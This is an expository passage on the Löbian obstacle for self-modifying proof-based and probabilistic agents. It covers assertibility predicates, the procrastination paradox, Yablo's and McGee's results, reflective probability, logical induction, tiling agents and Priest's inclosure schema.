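The converse of capture, "if Asb(A), then A", is called *release* and is not an axiom. Weaver thinks this principle is circular, because adopting it means trusting all proofs, including those that use release itself. The logic is intuitionistic, so we cannot assume "Asb(A) or not Asb(A)".

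The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture L is assertible. So L is false, and by capture ¬L is assertible. Release would now complete the paradox, because if L were assertible, it would be true. Since L is false, it is not assertible, which is equivalent to L. Without release, we can only conclude that if L is assertible, then so is 0 = 1, since both L and ¬L would be assertible.

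However, the system has the awkward consequence that an agent using it can never say that contradictions are not assertible. Since L is false, the system refutes "L is not assertible", and therefore also "0 = 1 is not assertible". In intuitionistic logic, this does not prove that 0 = 1 *is* assertible, and Weaver shows that the system never proves that.

Capture and release are the two halves of the truth schema, with assertibility in place of truth, and the Liar depends on both. Capture and axiom 5 also give the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem applies to Asb. The system therefore proves the instance of release for a sentence only if it proves the sentence itself. Omitting release deals with both the Liar and Löb's theorem, which makes it the closest to a common remedy of the repairs so far.

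Weaver adds an axiom stating that all the axioms above, and those of PA, are assertible. Capture makes the added axiom assertible too, and axioms 4 and 5 ensure that each line of a proof is assertible if the earlier lines are. By induction, the system proves that whatever it proves is assertible, which Weaver calls *assertible soundness*. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because without release the agent cannot infer that the system is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible.

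Assertible soundness is useful only if agents may act on it. Weaver therefore allows an agent to act on Asb(φ) whenever it may act on φ. All four of his problems then disappear. If an assistant has proved φ, then φ is assertible. If the agent knows that every A(n) has a proof, axiom 4 makes "for every n, A(n)" assertible. Asb(φ) also follows from either half of "φ or □φ". The permission is safe if the underlying arithmetic is sound, because the system then never proves Asb(φ) for a false arithmetical sentence φ, nor Asb(Asb(φ)), nor any longer version. Consistent axioms are not enough, because if one starts from PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

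Assertible soundness does not justify building an agent that acts by itself. Suppose A0 acts on proofs of Asb(S(x, y)). A1 can conclude only Asb(Asb(S(x, y))), because A0's proof adds another layer. If A0 may use up to k layers, A1 has to accept k + 1. Each successor therefore has to be stricter than the agent before it, which produces the same descending chain as before, with layers of assertibility in place of theories.

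Weaver suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, which avoids the problem but defeats the original purpose. Alternatively, agent number i may accept κᵢ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. Any proof uses only finitely many of these equations, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those, so the system is consistent. But it also proves that κ₁ is not 0, not 1, not 2 and so on, so κ₁ cannot be any ordinary number. This makes the system ω-inconsistent, like the waterfall, though the only falsehoods it proves are about the new symbols. Weaver thinks something like this is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem. Fallenstein's κ changes it by replacing "achieves the goal" with "is safe for κ steps".

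### The procrastination paradox

The lamp shows that an agent can wait for ever because of a false belief about set theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a simpler case, in which the agent waits for itself to act. Its goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, next time it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the button never gets pressed.

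Let P be the sentence "the button gets pressed at some time". If the agent reasons in a single theory that proves its own soundness schema, the theory proves P by the argument just given. It also proves that the agent will find this proof at every step, and hence that the button never gets pressed. The theory is therefore inconsistent, as expected from Löb's theorem.

If instead the agent reasons in W₀ at the first step, W₁ at the second and so on, there is no contradiction. W₀ proves P, and it also proves for each particular step that the agent does not press the button then. This is the ω-inconsistency of the waterfall, and in practice it means that the agent never presses the button.

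An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button at once, since it can't prove that leaving it alone is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore call the Löbian obstacle "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The obstacle prevents a real mistake, which any repair has to prevent by other means. Agents in the chain from T+1000 to T can put the task off a thousand times, but the last one has to do it. An agent using K derives "if κ > 1, then P", but its rule requires "if κ > 0, then P", so it presses the button. Weaver's agents, however, seem able to procrastinate, because nothing in his derivation stops each of them from being satisfied with activating the next.

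Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. If it finds no proof, it carries on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this default creates a second problem. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves anything, so the unchanged machine might by luck "prove" that it should take the best possible action. It therefore cannot prove that any change is strictly better than carrying on.

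The paradox arises whatever the details of the agent's surroundings, and knowing them better does not remove the need for trust. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) gives conditions under which an agent can approve a successor even if, for example, a cosmic ray might corrupt the successor's program. One condition is still that the agent can prove that the theory its successor uses is sound.

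### Yablo's list and McGee's theorem

Yablo's infinite list of sentences has almost the same structure. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable gives sentences Y(0), Y(1), Y(2), ..., where Y(n) is equivalent to "for every m greater than n, Y(m) is not true". Suppose a theory has the truth schema for each of these sentences separately. As in the informal argument, if Y(n) held, Y(n + 1) would be both untrue and true, so the theory proves for each n that Y(n) is not true. But the theory also proves that some sentence after Y(0) is true, because Y(0) is false.

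The result is ω-inconsistency, not a contradiction. Deriving a contradiction requires inferring that all the sentences are untrue from separate proofs that each one is, as the usual informal version of the paradox does. Any finite number of instances of the truth schema can hold together. For example, the instances up to Y(100) all hold if "true" applies to Y(101) and to nothing else on the list.

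Yablo's list, put in terms of the button, describes agents with perfect foresight who each press it if and only if no later agent will. No infinite line of agents can follow that rule. If one of them pressed the button, no later agent would, so the next agent should have pressed it too. If nobody pressed it, everyone should have. The rule for proof-based agents replaces "will" with "provably will". They can follow it, but only if none of them presses the button.

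*Waterfall Truth Predicates* connects the two cases directly. In Tarski's hierarchy, each truth predicate applies only to sentences whose own truth predicates have lower numbers. The post requires higher numbers instead, without end, and restricts the truth schema with a condition like ψ(n). A reply to the post argues that a slightly stricter condition makes the theory consistent if ZFC is. But by Yablo's argument, which uses an infinite list of sentences each stating that all later ones are false, the theory proves every sentence on the list false, and seen from outside the theory, that makes them all true.

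McGee's theorem derives the same defect from a single sentence. It applies to any theory that contains arithmetic and a truth predicate and meets four conditions: whatever the theory proves, it also proves to be true; what follows from truths by modus ponens is true; a sentence and its negation are never both true; and if A(n) is true for every n, then so is "for every n, A(n)". For a sentence μ, let μ₀ be μ, μ₁ be "μ is true", μ₂ be "'μ is true' is true", and so on. The diagonal lemma lets us choose a μ equivalent to "for some n, μₙ is not true".

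1. Suppose μ is false. Then every μₙ is true, including μ itself.
2. Since μₙ₊₁ is the sentence "μₙ is true", that sentence is true for every n. By the fourth condition, "for every n, μₙ is true" is true.
3. But that sentence is equivalent to ¬μ, so μ and ¬μ are both true, which the third condition excludes.
4. So the theory proves μ, and by the first condition it proves that μ₀ is true, that μ₁ is true, and so on.
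5. Yet μ states that some μₙ is not true.

Friedman and Sheard's theory FS meets all four conditions. Weaver's assertibility predicate meets all but the third, because the system cannot prove that a sentence and its negation are never both assertible.

### Is endless deferral a second source?

In each of these cases, every member of an infinite sequence passes something on to the next. One could see this as a different source of trouble from the Liar's, since no agent in the waterfall relies on itself and no sentence on Yablo's list seems to refer to itself.

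The proofs suggest otherwise. Stating the whole sequence in a finite theory requires a single formula that describes all its members, and the diagonal lemma supplies that formula for Yablo's list. Łełyk and Walsh use the same lemma to define their version of the waterfall. Löb's theorem shows that the first waterfall is inconsistent and that the second is wrong about ZFC. McGee's theorem also follows from Löb's, and its infinite sequence comes from a single diagonal sentence.

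Unlike the Liar, deferral needs a sequence with no last member. A deadline for pressing the button removes the procrastination paradox, but it doesn't help A1 trust A0 about the registers, where two agents and one sentence are enough to produce the obstacle. ψ(n) gives A1 that trust but still lets the agents procrastinate. Both problems seem to share the diagonal argument. Whether it leads to a contradiction or to a false belief about infinity depends on whether a single finite proof can cover the whole sequence.

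## Agents that trust by probability

All the agents discussed so far act only on proofs. People trust a calculator or a colleague without proving that either is always right, and perhaps an agent could likewise trust its successor by judging that the successor's conclusions are very likely true. On this view, the obstacle comes from demanding certainty. But Soares and Fallenstein remark that early attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences met many of the same obstacles, so dropping that demand may not be enough.

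### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a language to refer to the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to the sentence φ. P is *coherent* if it gives every logical truth probability 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and χ) + P(φ and not χ). An agent with coherent probabilities is in effect unsure which complete, consistent theory is true. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to draw such a theory at random. As in Henkin's procedure, one goes through all the sentences in order, but settles each one that is still open by tossing a coin weighted according to P. The finished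 theory then contains φ with probability P(φ).

Now add a symbol Pr to the language of T, so that the agent can reason about its own probabilities. P(φ) is the number itself, and Pr(⌜φ⌝) is the agent's term for it. The agent should be certain of T's theorems, and ideally it would also be right about itself, so that for all fractions a and b

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 (informally, "I am not certain of this sentence").

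1. Suppose P(G) < 1. Then the agent is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, so it is certain of G, and P(G) = 1. This is a contradiction.
2. So P(G) = 1. Since G is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, the agent is certain of that too.
3. By the principle read from right to left, P(G) < 1, which contradicts line 2.

Christiano and his co-authors keep only the left-to-right direction, which they call the *reflection principle*: if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1. The derivation then stops at line 2. The agent is certain of G and also certain that it isn't certain of G. It is wrong about itself, but by less than any positive fraction, because it is also certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) is above 0.999, and the same holds for any number of nines.

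### "My probability is below one half"

Let H be a sentence equivalent to Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½. If P(H) were below ½, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above ½, the agent would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly ½.

The agent therefore gives even odds that its probability for H is below ½, though it is certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post announcing the result, has a similar example with a threshold of 30%. In that example, the agent gives a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under the threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

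The agent is certain that Pr(⌜H⌝) is not below ½ by as much as 1/10, 1/100, or 1/n for any ordinary number n. Yet it gives probability ½ to the statement that for *some* n, Pr(⌜H⌝) is below ½ by at least 1/n. Such an n would have to be one of the "infinite" elements. This is again ω-inconsistency, in a probabilistic form, and the reflection principle makes it unavoidable. If the agent gave "some n has the property A" probability 0 whenever it gave each instance probability 0, it would have to give H probability 0 instead of ½.

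Tarski's theorem also limits agents that do keep to the ordinary numbers. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) follows Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in considering probability functions that interpret arithmetic as being about only these numbers. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function for the whole language, because it would also define arithmetical truth.

### Why such probabilities exist

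In terms of Lawvere's theorem, the simplest reason why probability can succeed where truth fails is that negation has a fixed point on the interval from 0 to 1 but not on the two values "true" and "false". On the interval, negation maps x to 1 − x, which leaves ½ unchanged.

That is not quite enough for H, because its threshold produces a jump. H is true, and should have probability 1, if the agent gives it a probability below ½; otherwise it is false and should have probability 0. This map from the assigned probability to the correct one has no fixed point. Łukasiewicz's logic had to exclude predicates with such jumps from the language. Christiano and his co-authors keep them and relax what the agent must know about itself. When the agent's probability for H is exactly ½, the map may return any value from 0 to 1, so ½ can be a fixed point.

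Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers maps of this kind, which take each point to a *set* of points. The *Walkthrough* sketches the proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take all the coherent assignments that give T's theorems probability 1. A weighted average of two of them is another, and so is any limit of them.
2. For each assignment Q, let F(Q) be the set of assignments that are right about Q. They give probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < Q(φ) < b.
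3. F(Q) has at least one member, because we can take a model of T and let Pr stand for Q in it. Averages of members are members too.
4. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and R₁, R₂, …, taken from F(Q₁), F(Q₂), …, approach R. If a < Q(φ) < b, then from some point on a < Qₙ(φ) < b, so Rₙ gives "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" probability 1. R therefore does too, and R belongs to F(Q).
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to F(P), so P is right about itself.

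Line 4 shows why the agent cannot have exact knowledge. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do all values close enough to it. But if Q(φ) is exactly ½, the values Qₙ(φ) may approach ½ without reaching it.

The draft ends with the suggestion that Tarski's theorem is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision demanded" by certainty, which seems too strong. Pr is a new symbol for what an agent believes, so the language still has no formula for truth. The agent must also accept beliefs about "infinite" numbers to have its self-knowledge.

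### Certainty about certainty

The agent satisfies the reflection principle but cannot be certain of it. Suppose it were certain of the principle, and also certain that it gives equivalent sentences the same probability. The agent is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, so by the principle it would conclude that it is certain of "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". Since that sentence is equivalent to G, it would also conclude that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, which is a contradiction. Much as T cannot prove its soundness schema even if every instance is true, the agent cannot affirm the principle that makes it reliable about itself. According to the *Walkthrough*, nobody yet knew whether the agent could satisfy a weaker principle and also be certain of it.

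A result in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) is even closer to the second incompleteness theorem. It starts from minimal axioms for probability and adds the principle that an agent who is certain of φ is also certain that they are certain of φ. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not certain".

1. It is certain that if λ is certain, then λ is false. So if it is certain that λ is certain, ¬λ is certain.
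2. If λ is certain, then by the added principle it is certain that λ is certain, so ¬λ is certain too.
3. A sentence and its negation are never both certain. So λ is not certain, which is what λ states.
4. This proves λ, so λ is certain, which contradicts line 3.

The proof uses necessitation, distribution and a counterpart of the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable, and line 3 plays the role of consistency. An agent that holds general principles about its own certainties can therefore face the same problem as one that reasons about its own proofs.

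High probability does not obey distribution. If an agent gives 0.91 to φ → χ and 0.91 to φ, it may give χ only 0.82, which is below a threshold of 0.9. Löb's proof uses distribution at several steps, so it fails for an agent that requires only high probability.

### The button again

Agents that settle for high probability can still procrastinate. Fallenstein found that Christiano's logic still admits the procrastination paradox. To see how, suppose an infinite line of agents share the same reflective P. Agent n presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let E(n) be the sentence "some agent after n presses".

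1. Suppose P(E(n)) < 1. Since E(n + 1) implies E(n), P(E(n + 1)) < 1 as well.
2. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that Pr(⌜E(n + 1)⌝) < 1, and hence that agent n + 1 presses.
3. But then they are certain of E(n), so P(E(n)) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
4. So P(E(n)) = 1 for every n, and nobody presses the button.

Suppose instead that each agent presses unless it gives a probability of at least 0.99 to a later agent pressing. The same argument works with 0.99 in place of 1 in line 1. Every agent then gives E(n) a probability of at least 0.99, and again nobody presses. This counts against the view that the demand for certainty is the sole cause of the problem.

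For H, an agent can hold a slightly false belief about its own probability without harm. The same kind of error makes the whole line of agents fail, because each decision depends on a belief about infinitely many later decisions. In the theorem Yudkowsky reported about infinite sequences of theories, the false belief about infinity also appears only when the sequence has no end.

A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a more ordinary decision that goes wrong. Option A pays 10 if a certain sentence K is false and nothing if K is true, and option B pays 5. K is equivalent to "Pr(⌜K⌝) < 0.1", so its probability is 0.1, and A is worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent takes B and assigns an infinitely small probability to taking A. To work out how likely K is *if it takes A*, it divides one infinitely small number by another. The reflection principle puts no limit on the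 result, which may be above ½. If it is, A looks worse than B, so the agent takes B.

*Reflective oracles* apply the same idea to programs. An oracle answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability above ½?", where the program may toss coins and consult the oracle itself. If a program consults the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, any fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly ½, so it can answer "yes" half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability ½, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

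*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that reflective oracles have the same problem with the button. For every agent, they can consistently give probability 1 to "this agent or a later one presses", even though no agent ever presses it. Each answer depends on the next, and there is no last answer to check them against. The post mentions Fallenstein's suggestion to consider only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference.

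One commenter on the post finds the problem hard to take seriously because real agents never face infinitely many choices. Another replies that people see at once that someone has to press the button, a point the commenter credits to Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*. A theory that doesn't account for this leaves out part of human reasoning, so it may be hard to know where else to trust it.

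### Prices instead of proofs

According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, dealing with the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. No program can even approximate the P of the fixed-point proof, because such a program could separate the sentences T proves (probability 1) from those T refutes (probability 0), which no program can do.

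*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore drops the requirement that probabilities be coherent at any particular time and instead requires them to improve over time. Its algorithm treats probabilities as prices. Each day it sets prices for finitely many sentences, and a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that must compute their trades in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all the truth values that the proofs found so far leave open, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

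For example, suppose a simple program can list theorems of T whose proofs are very long. If their prices stayed at 60 cents, a trader could buy each one as it appeared and eventually make any amount of money. The prices must therefore approach $1, often getting close long before the proofs are available to the market.

To find the prices, the algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and combines them into one. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that the trades change continuously with the prices.

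This condition also keeps Liar-like sentences from disrupting the market. Consider, for each day n, the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If such prices stayed well below 50 cents, the sentences would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If they stayed well above, a trader could profit by selling. The prices therefore converge to 50 cents. A trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents could prevent this convergence, but the condition rules out such trades.

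*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares such sentences to asking you how likely this claim is to be true: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." By then, your probability should be so close to 80% that you can't tell whether it is above or below.

### What an inductor trusts

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about self-trust. Let φₙ be a sentence that a program can quickly find from the number n, and let f(n) be some later day. Roughly, if the inductor on day n conditions on the assumption that its probability for φₙ on day f(n) will be above p, it assigns φₙ a probability of at least about p.

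The exact version replaces the condition "above p" with a weight w. This is 0 if the later price is at most p, rises steadily as the price goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 from there on. Let Eₙ be the inductor's expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

except for an error that shrinks to zero as n increases.

A sharp condition would fail for Liar-like sentences. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below p". Given that this price is above p, φₙ is false, so its probability should be 0, not p. With the weight w, both sides of the inequality are near 0, because the later price will be so close to p that the expected value of w is tiny.

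Such trust does not bring back the problem from Löb's theorem, that T proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ. An inductor can consider φ likely *given* that it will later believe φ, yet consider φ very unlikely because it doesn't expect to believe it. It can therefore trust its future opinion of S(5, 5) in this way without being led to accept S(5, 5).

Another theorem about logical inductors applies more directly to the registers. For any computable function f, the price of "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) characters" approaches $1 as n grows. T has a short refutation of S(5, 5), so if A0 found a proof of S(5, 5), the two together would give a contradiction only slightly longer than that proof. So if A1 is a logical inductor and A0 searches proofs of at most f(n) characters, A1 eventually becomes almost sure that A0 will not write 5 and 5. Unlike a proof-based agent, A1 needn't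 search all those proofs itself. The price of "T has no contradiction of *any* length" settles between $0 and $1, so A1 keeps some doubt about T as a whole.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't specify a day by which the inductor's trust in itself is justified, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. The self-trust theorem covers the same algorithm's later beliefs, not a different successor's beliefs or either one's actions. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

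### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

The 2013 announcement also asked for a worked example of a self-modifying agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses this part of the problem. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong had not shown that any probabilistic agents trust their successors, and the paper sketches theorems stating that some do.

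These agents maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. An agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. This is a lower standard than proving that the later version is right, since an agent can leave it alone just because it knows of nothing better.

They use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed. An agent that follows it responds to each observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives the agent $100 if the coin lands tails and the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that follows the usual decision theories refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay. An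 updateless agent already pays after heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues then need only assume that outcomes depend on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Under this assumption, any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it. But this explains little about trust, because the agent has already worked out everything it will do, contrary to the Vingean principle.

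The other version chooses each response separately, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so any theorem about this version must exclude such cases.

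Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then so is each of its actions taken separately. They admit that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem uses weaker assumptions and considers only modifications that fix one later response. The proof is a comparison of expected values:

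1. Forcing a response r later is worth as much as acting the same way now, without modification, and then choosing r later.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best combination of a present action and a later response.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best present action followed by "whichever later response belongs to the best combination".
4. The agent knows its own rule for choosing, and expects that rule to select this response.
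5. So forcing r is worth no more than the best present action that leaves the later choice free.

In line 2 the agent considers particular responses, but in line 3 it has only a description of one. The step between them assumes that the agent's estimate for "whichever response is best" is at least as high as its estimate for any response it can name. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. Because the agent's estimates also refer to its other estimates, Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's framework to avoid contradictions, though no program can compute it.

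*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up that does not seem to have had peer review, weakens the assumption behind line 3. If the estimate falls short by at most ε, the agent prefers a modification by at most ε, so the error does not grow along the chain. The follow-up then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and learns from the results. Its *average* error goes to zero if the agent must keep exploring, or if a further condition holds on how its choices in different situations are related. But large errors can still occur at ever longer intervals, and a single irreversible change during one of these errors could ruin the agent.

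### Does this assume what it should prove?

One objection is that these theorems assume the trust they are meant to justify. The objection clearly applies to the version that Demski and colleagues themselves found unsatisfying. It applies only partly to the main theorem, since the agent has to reason from its own decision rule to the conclusion that a later choice needs no correction. Some assumption is unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged.

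Assuming trust here also differs from assuming it for proof-based agents, because no consistent theory T can prove its own soundness schema, whereas nobody has derived a contradiction from the main theorem's assumptions. However, Demski and colleagues don't construct a realistic agent that satisfies those assumptions. We still need to explain how an agent could come to have accurate expectations about choices it cannot foresee. The follow-up proposes that the agent could learn these expectations, which at least avoids assuming them from the start.

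*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* claims instead that trust should not rest on a proof of soundness. Soundness connects a theory's symbols with what they stand for, and the essay argues that this connection lies outside the theory. On this view, A1 needs A0 only to produce valid proofs, whatever A0 believes about them.

This works for an assistant's finished proofs but, as before, not for an A0 that builds successors. In the discussion below the essay, a critic asks what the agent would do differently, and the essay's author replies that the agent's reasoning does not change. If so, the proof that the agent cannot approve its successor still applies.

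The critic suggests that logical induction may already be the kind of theory the essay calls for, because neither the algorithm nor the theorems about it depend on what the symbols mean. An inductor comes to rely on its later prices without needing an axiom that they are right, because no trader can keep making money by betting against them.

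## What would count as a shared source

The views discussed so far apply different standards for when two results have the same source. Two results pass the *form test*, suggested by Lawvere's theorem, if their proofs have the same form. They pass the *derivation test*, suggested by Visser's derivation, if one follows from the other. They pass the *repair test*, suggested by Priest's argument about contraction, if one repair blocks both.

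### Three tests that can disagree

Two problems can pass one of these tests and fail another. A debt at compound interest and the bacteria in milk grow according to the same equation, so they pass the form test, but neither follows from the other, and refrigeration slows only the bacteria. Switching off the electricity stops both a smoking toaster and a humming radio, so they pass the repair test, although their faults may be unrelated. If a leaking pipe has burnt out a socket, the damage follows from the leak, but mending the pipe does not mend the socket.

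The tests can disagree in logic too. Gödel's theorem and the puzzle about an unread clause share a diagonal step, but only the puzzle goes away when someone gets more information. This is because, as Luo and Xu point out, each theory has its own Gödel sentence, so a stronger theory has a new one, whereas the puzzle's question stays the same however many clauses one has read.

The derivation test is hard to apply to theorems, because any theorem follows trivially from any other. The test therefore has to consider which further premises a derivation needs. Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem can each be derived from the other. The repair test is too easy to pass if the repair is drastic enough. For example, giving up modus ponens blocks nearly every argument in this subject, both good and bad.

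### Priest's inclosure schema

*In Search of a Uniform Solution* (Weber 2021) considers two possible explanations of the paradoxes, Lawvere's theorem and Priest's *inclosure schema*. The schema, which develops an idea Bertrand Russell had in 1905, describes an operation that takes any set of things of a certain sort and produces another thing of that sort that is not in the set.

As Priest (2010), in *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference*, sets it out, let Ω be the set of all things with a certain property, let δ be an operation that turns a set X into a single object, and let θ be a condition on sets. An inclosure paradox arises when the following all appear to be true:

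- *Existence.* Ω exists and meets condition θ.
- *Transcendence.* If X is a subset of Ω that meets θ, then δ(X) is not in X.
- *Closure.* If X is a subset of Ω that meets θ, then δ(X) is in Ω.

Since Ω is a subset of itself, δ(Ω) is then both outside Ω and inside it. For example, if Ω is the set of all ordinals and δ(X) is the least ordinal greater than every member of X, then δ(Ω) is an ordinal greater than all ordinals, including itself. This example doesn't need the condition θ.

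For the Liar, Ω is the set of true sentences, θ is the condition that the language has a name for X, and δ(X) is a sentence σ equivalent to "σ is not in X".

1. Suppose X contains only true sentences.
2. If σ were in X, it would be true, and so it would not be in X. Hence σ is not in X, which is Transcendence.
3. That is what σ states, so σ is true, which is Closure.
4. If X is the set of all true sentences, σ is the Liar sentence, and it is both true and not true.

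Smaller sets cause no trouble. If X contains only "0 = 0", then σ is just a true sentence that isn't in X.

### Trying to fit Löb's theorem

To adapt this to proof, let Ω be the set of T's theorems, and let θ be the condition that a program can list X. Transcendence still holds. If σ were in X, the program would eventually list it, so T could prove that σ is in X and therefore refute σ. But every member of X is a theorem, so T would also prove σ, which is impossible because T is consistent.

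Closure now requires T to *prove* σ. If X is finite, T can check that σ is not in it, so T proves σ. But if X is the set of all T's theorems, σ is Gödel's sentence G, which T does not prove, so Closure fails in the only case where it would produce a contradiction.

The soundness schema would fill this gap. If T proved □G → G, it would prove G, and both conditions would hold for the set of all theorems. By Montague's theorem, then, no consistent T proves every instance of the schema.

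Paradoxes and theorems often share an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that applying the proof of Cantor's theorem to the set of all sets produces the contradiction in Russell's paradox. Higuchi adds that this contradiction counts against the principle that every condition defines a set, not against the diagonal argument. So Löb's theorem could share a source with the Liar even though it isn't a contradiction.

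The more serious difficulty is that Löb's theorem covers every sentence φ, not just G. For the schema to include the theorem, σ would have to be equivalent to "if σ is in X, then φ". When X is the set of all theorems, this is the sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem. If T proves □φ → φ, it proves ψ, so Closure holds. Transcendence would require T not to prove ψ. We have reason to expect this only if T refutes φ, because a proof of ψ would then lead to a contradiction. The schema therefore covers S(5, 5) but not Goldbach's conjecture, although Löb's theorem applies to both in the same way.

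Curry's paradox fails to fit for the same reason. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013) quotes Priest's reply that Curry paradoxes "belong to a quite different family" because they do not involve negation. The post calls this odd, since the schema was meant to cover paradoxes of self-reference in general. In the discussion below the post, its author explains Priest's reply using the Curry sentence "if this is true, it is sunny today". On a sunny day the conclusion is true, so there is no contradiction, though proving the weather this way is still suspicious. According to *Further thoughts on Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013), Priest seems to have shifted the schema's intended scope slightly since his original claim.

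The post also objects that the schema fits too many arguments, including Cantor's proof that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers, which nobody now considers paradoxical. Priest requires the premises to be true, or at least to appear so, but the post replies that people often disagree about exactly that. According to the post, whether an argument is a paradox depends partly on what people already believe. Galileo was puzzled that there are as many square numbers as whole numbers, but Cantor was not. Similarly, Löb's theorem may look paradoxical to someone who, like Priest, expects a good system of arithmetic to prove its own soundness.

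### A form that does fit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) describes a different general form, which doesn't require a contradiction. Let ⊙ be any operation that turns a sentence α into another sentence ⊙α, and suppose that for a given φ:

- If T proves both α and ⊙α, then T proves φ.
- If T proves α → ⊙α, then T proves ⊙α.

If some sentence μ is equivalent to ⊙μ, then T proves φ. T proves μ → ⊙μ by the equivalence, so it proves ⊙μ by the second condition. It therefore also proves μ, and so it proves φ by the first condition.

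For the Liar, ⊙α is "not α", and the truth schema makes the Liar sentence equivalent to its own negation. For Curry's paradox, ⊙α is "if α, then φ". Löb's theorem also fits, with ⊙α as □α → φ. Necessitation gives the first condition, and the three derivability conditions and the supposition □φ → φ give the second. This likeness is closer than the one Lawvere's theorem provides, because it covers the steps after the diagonal sentence.

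The history supports the comparison. Löb credited the referee of his 1955 paper, now known to have been Leon Henkin, with observing that the paper's method of proof also yields a paradox in ordinary language. This was the truth version of Curry's paradox, which Peter Geach published independently in the same year. Curry's own version, from 1942, was about properties.

### The principle of uniform solution

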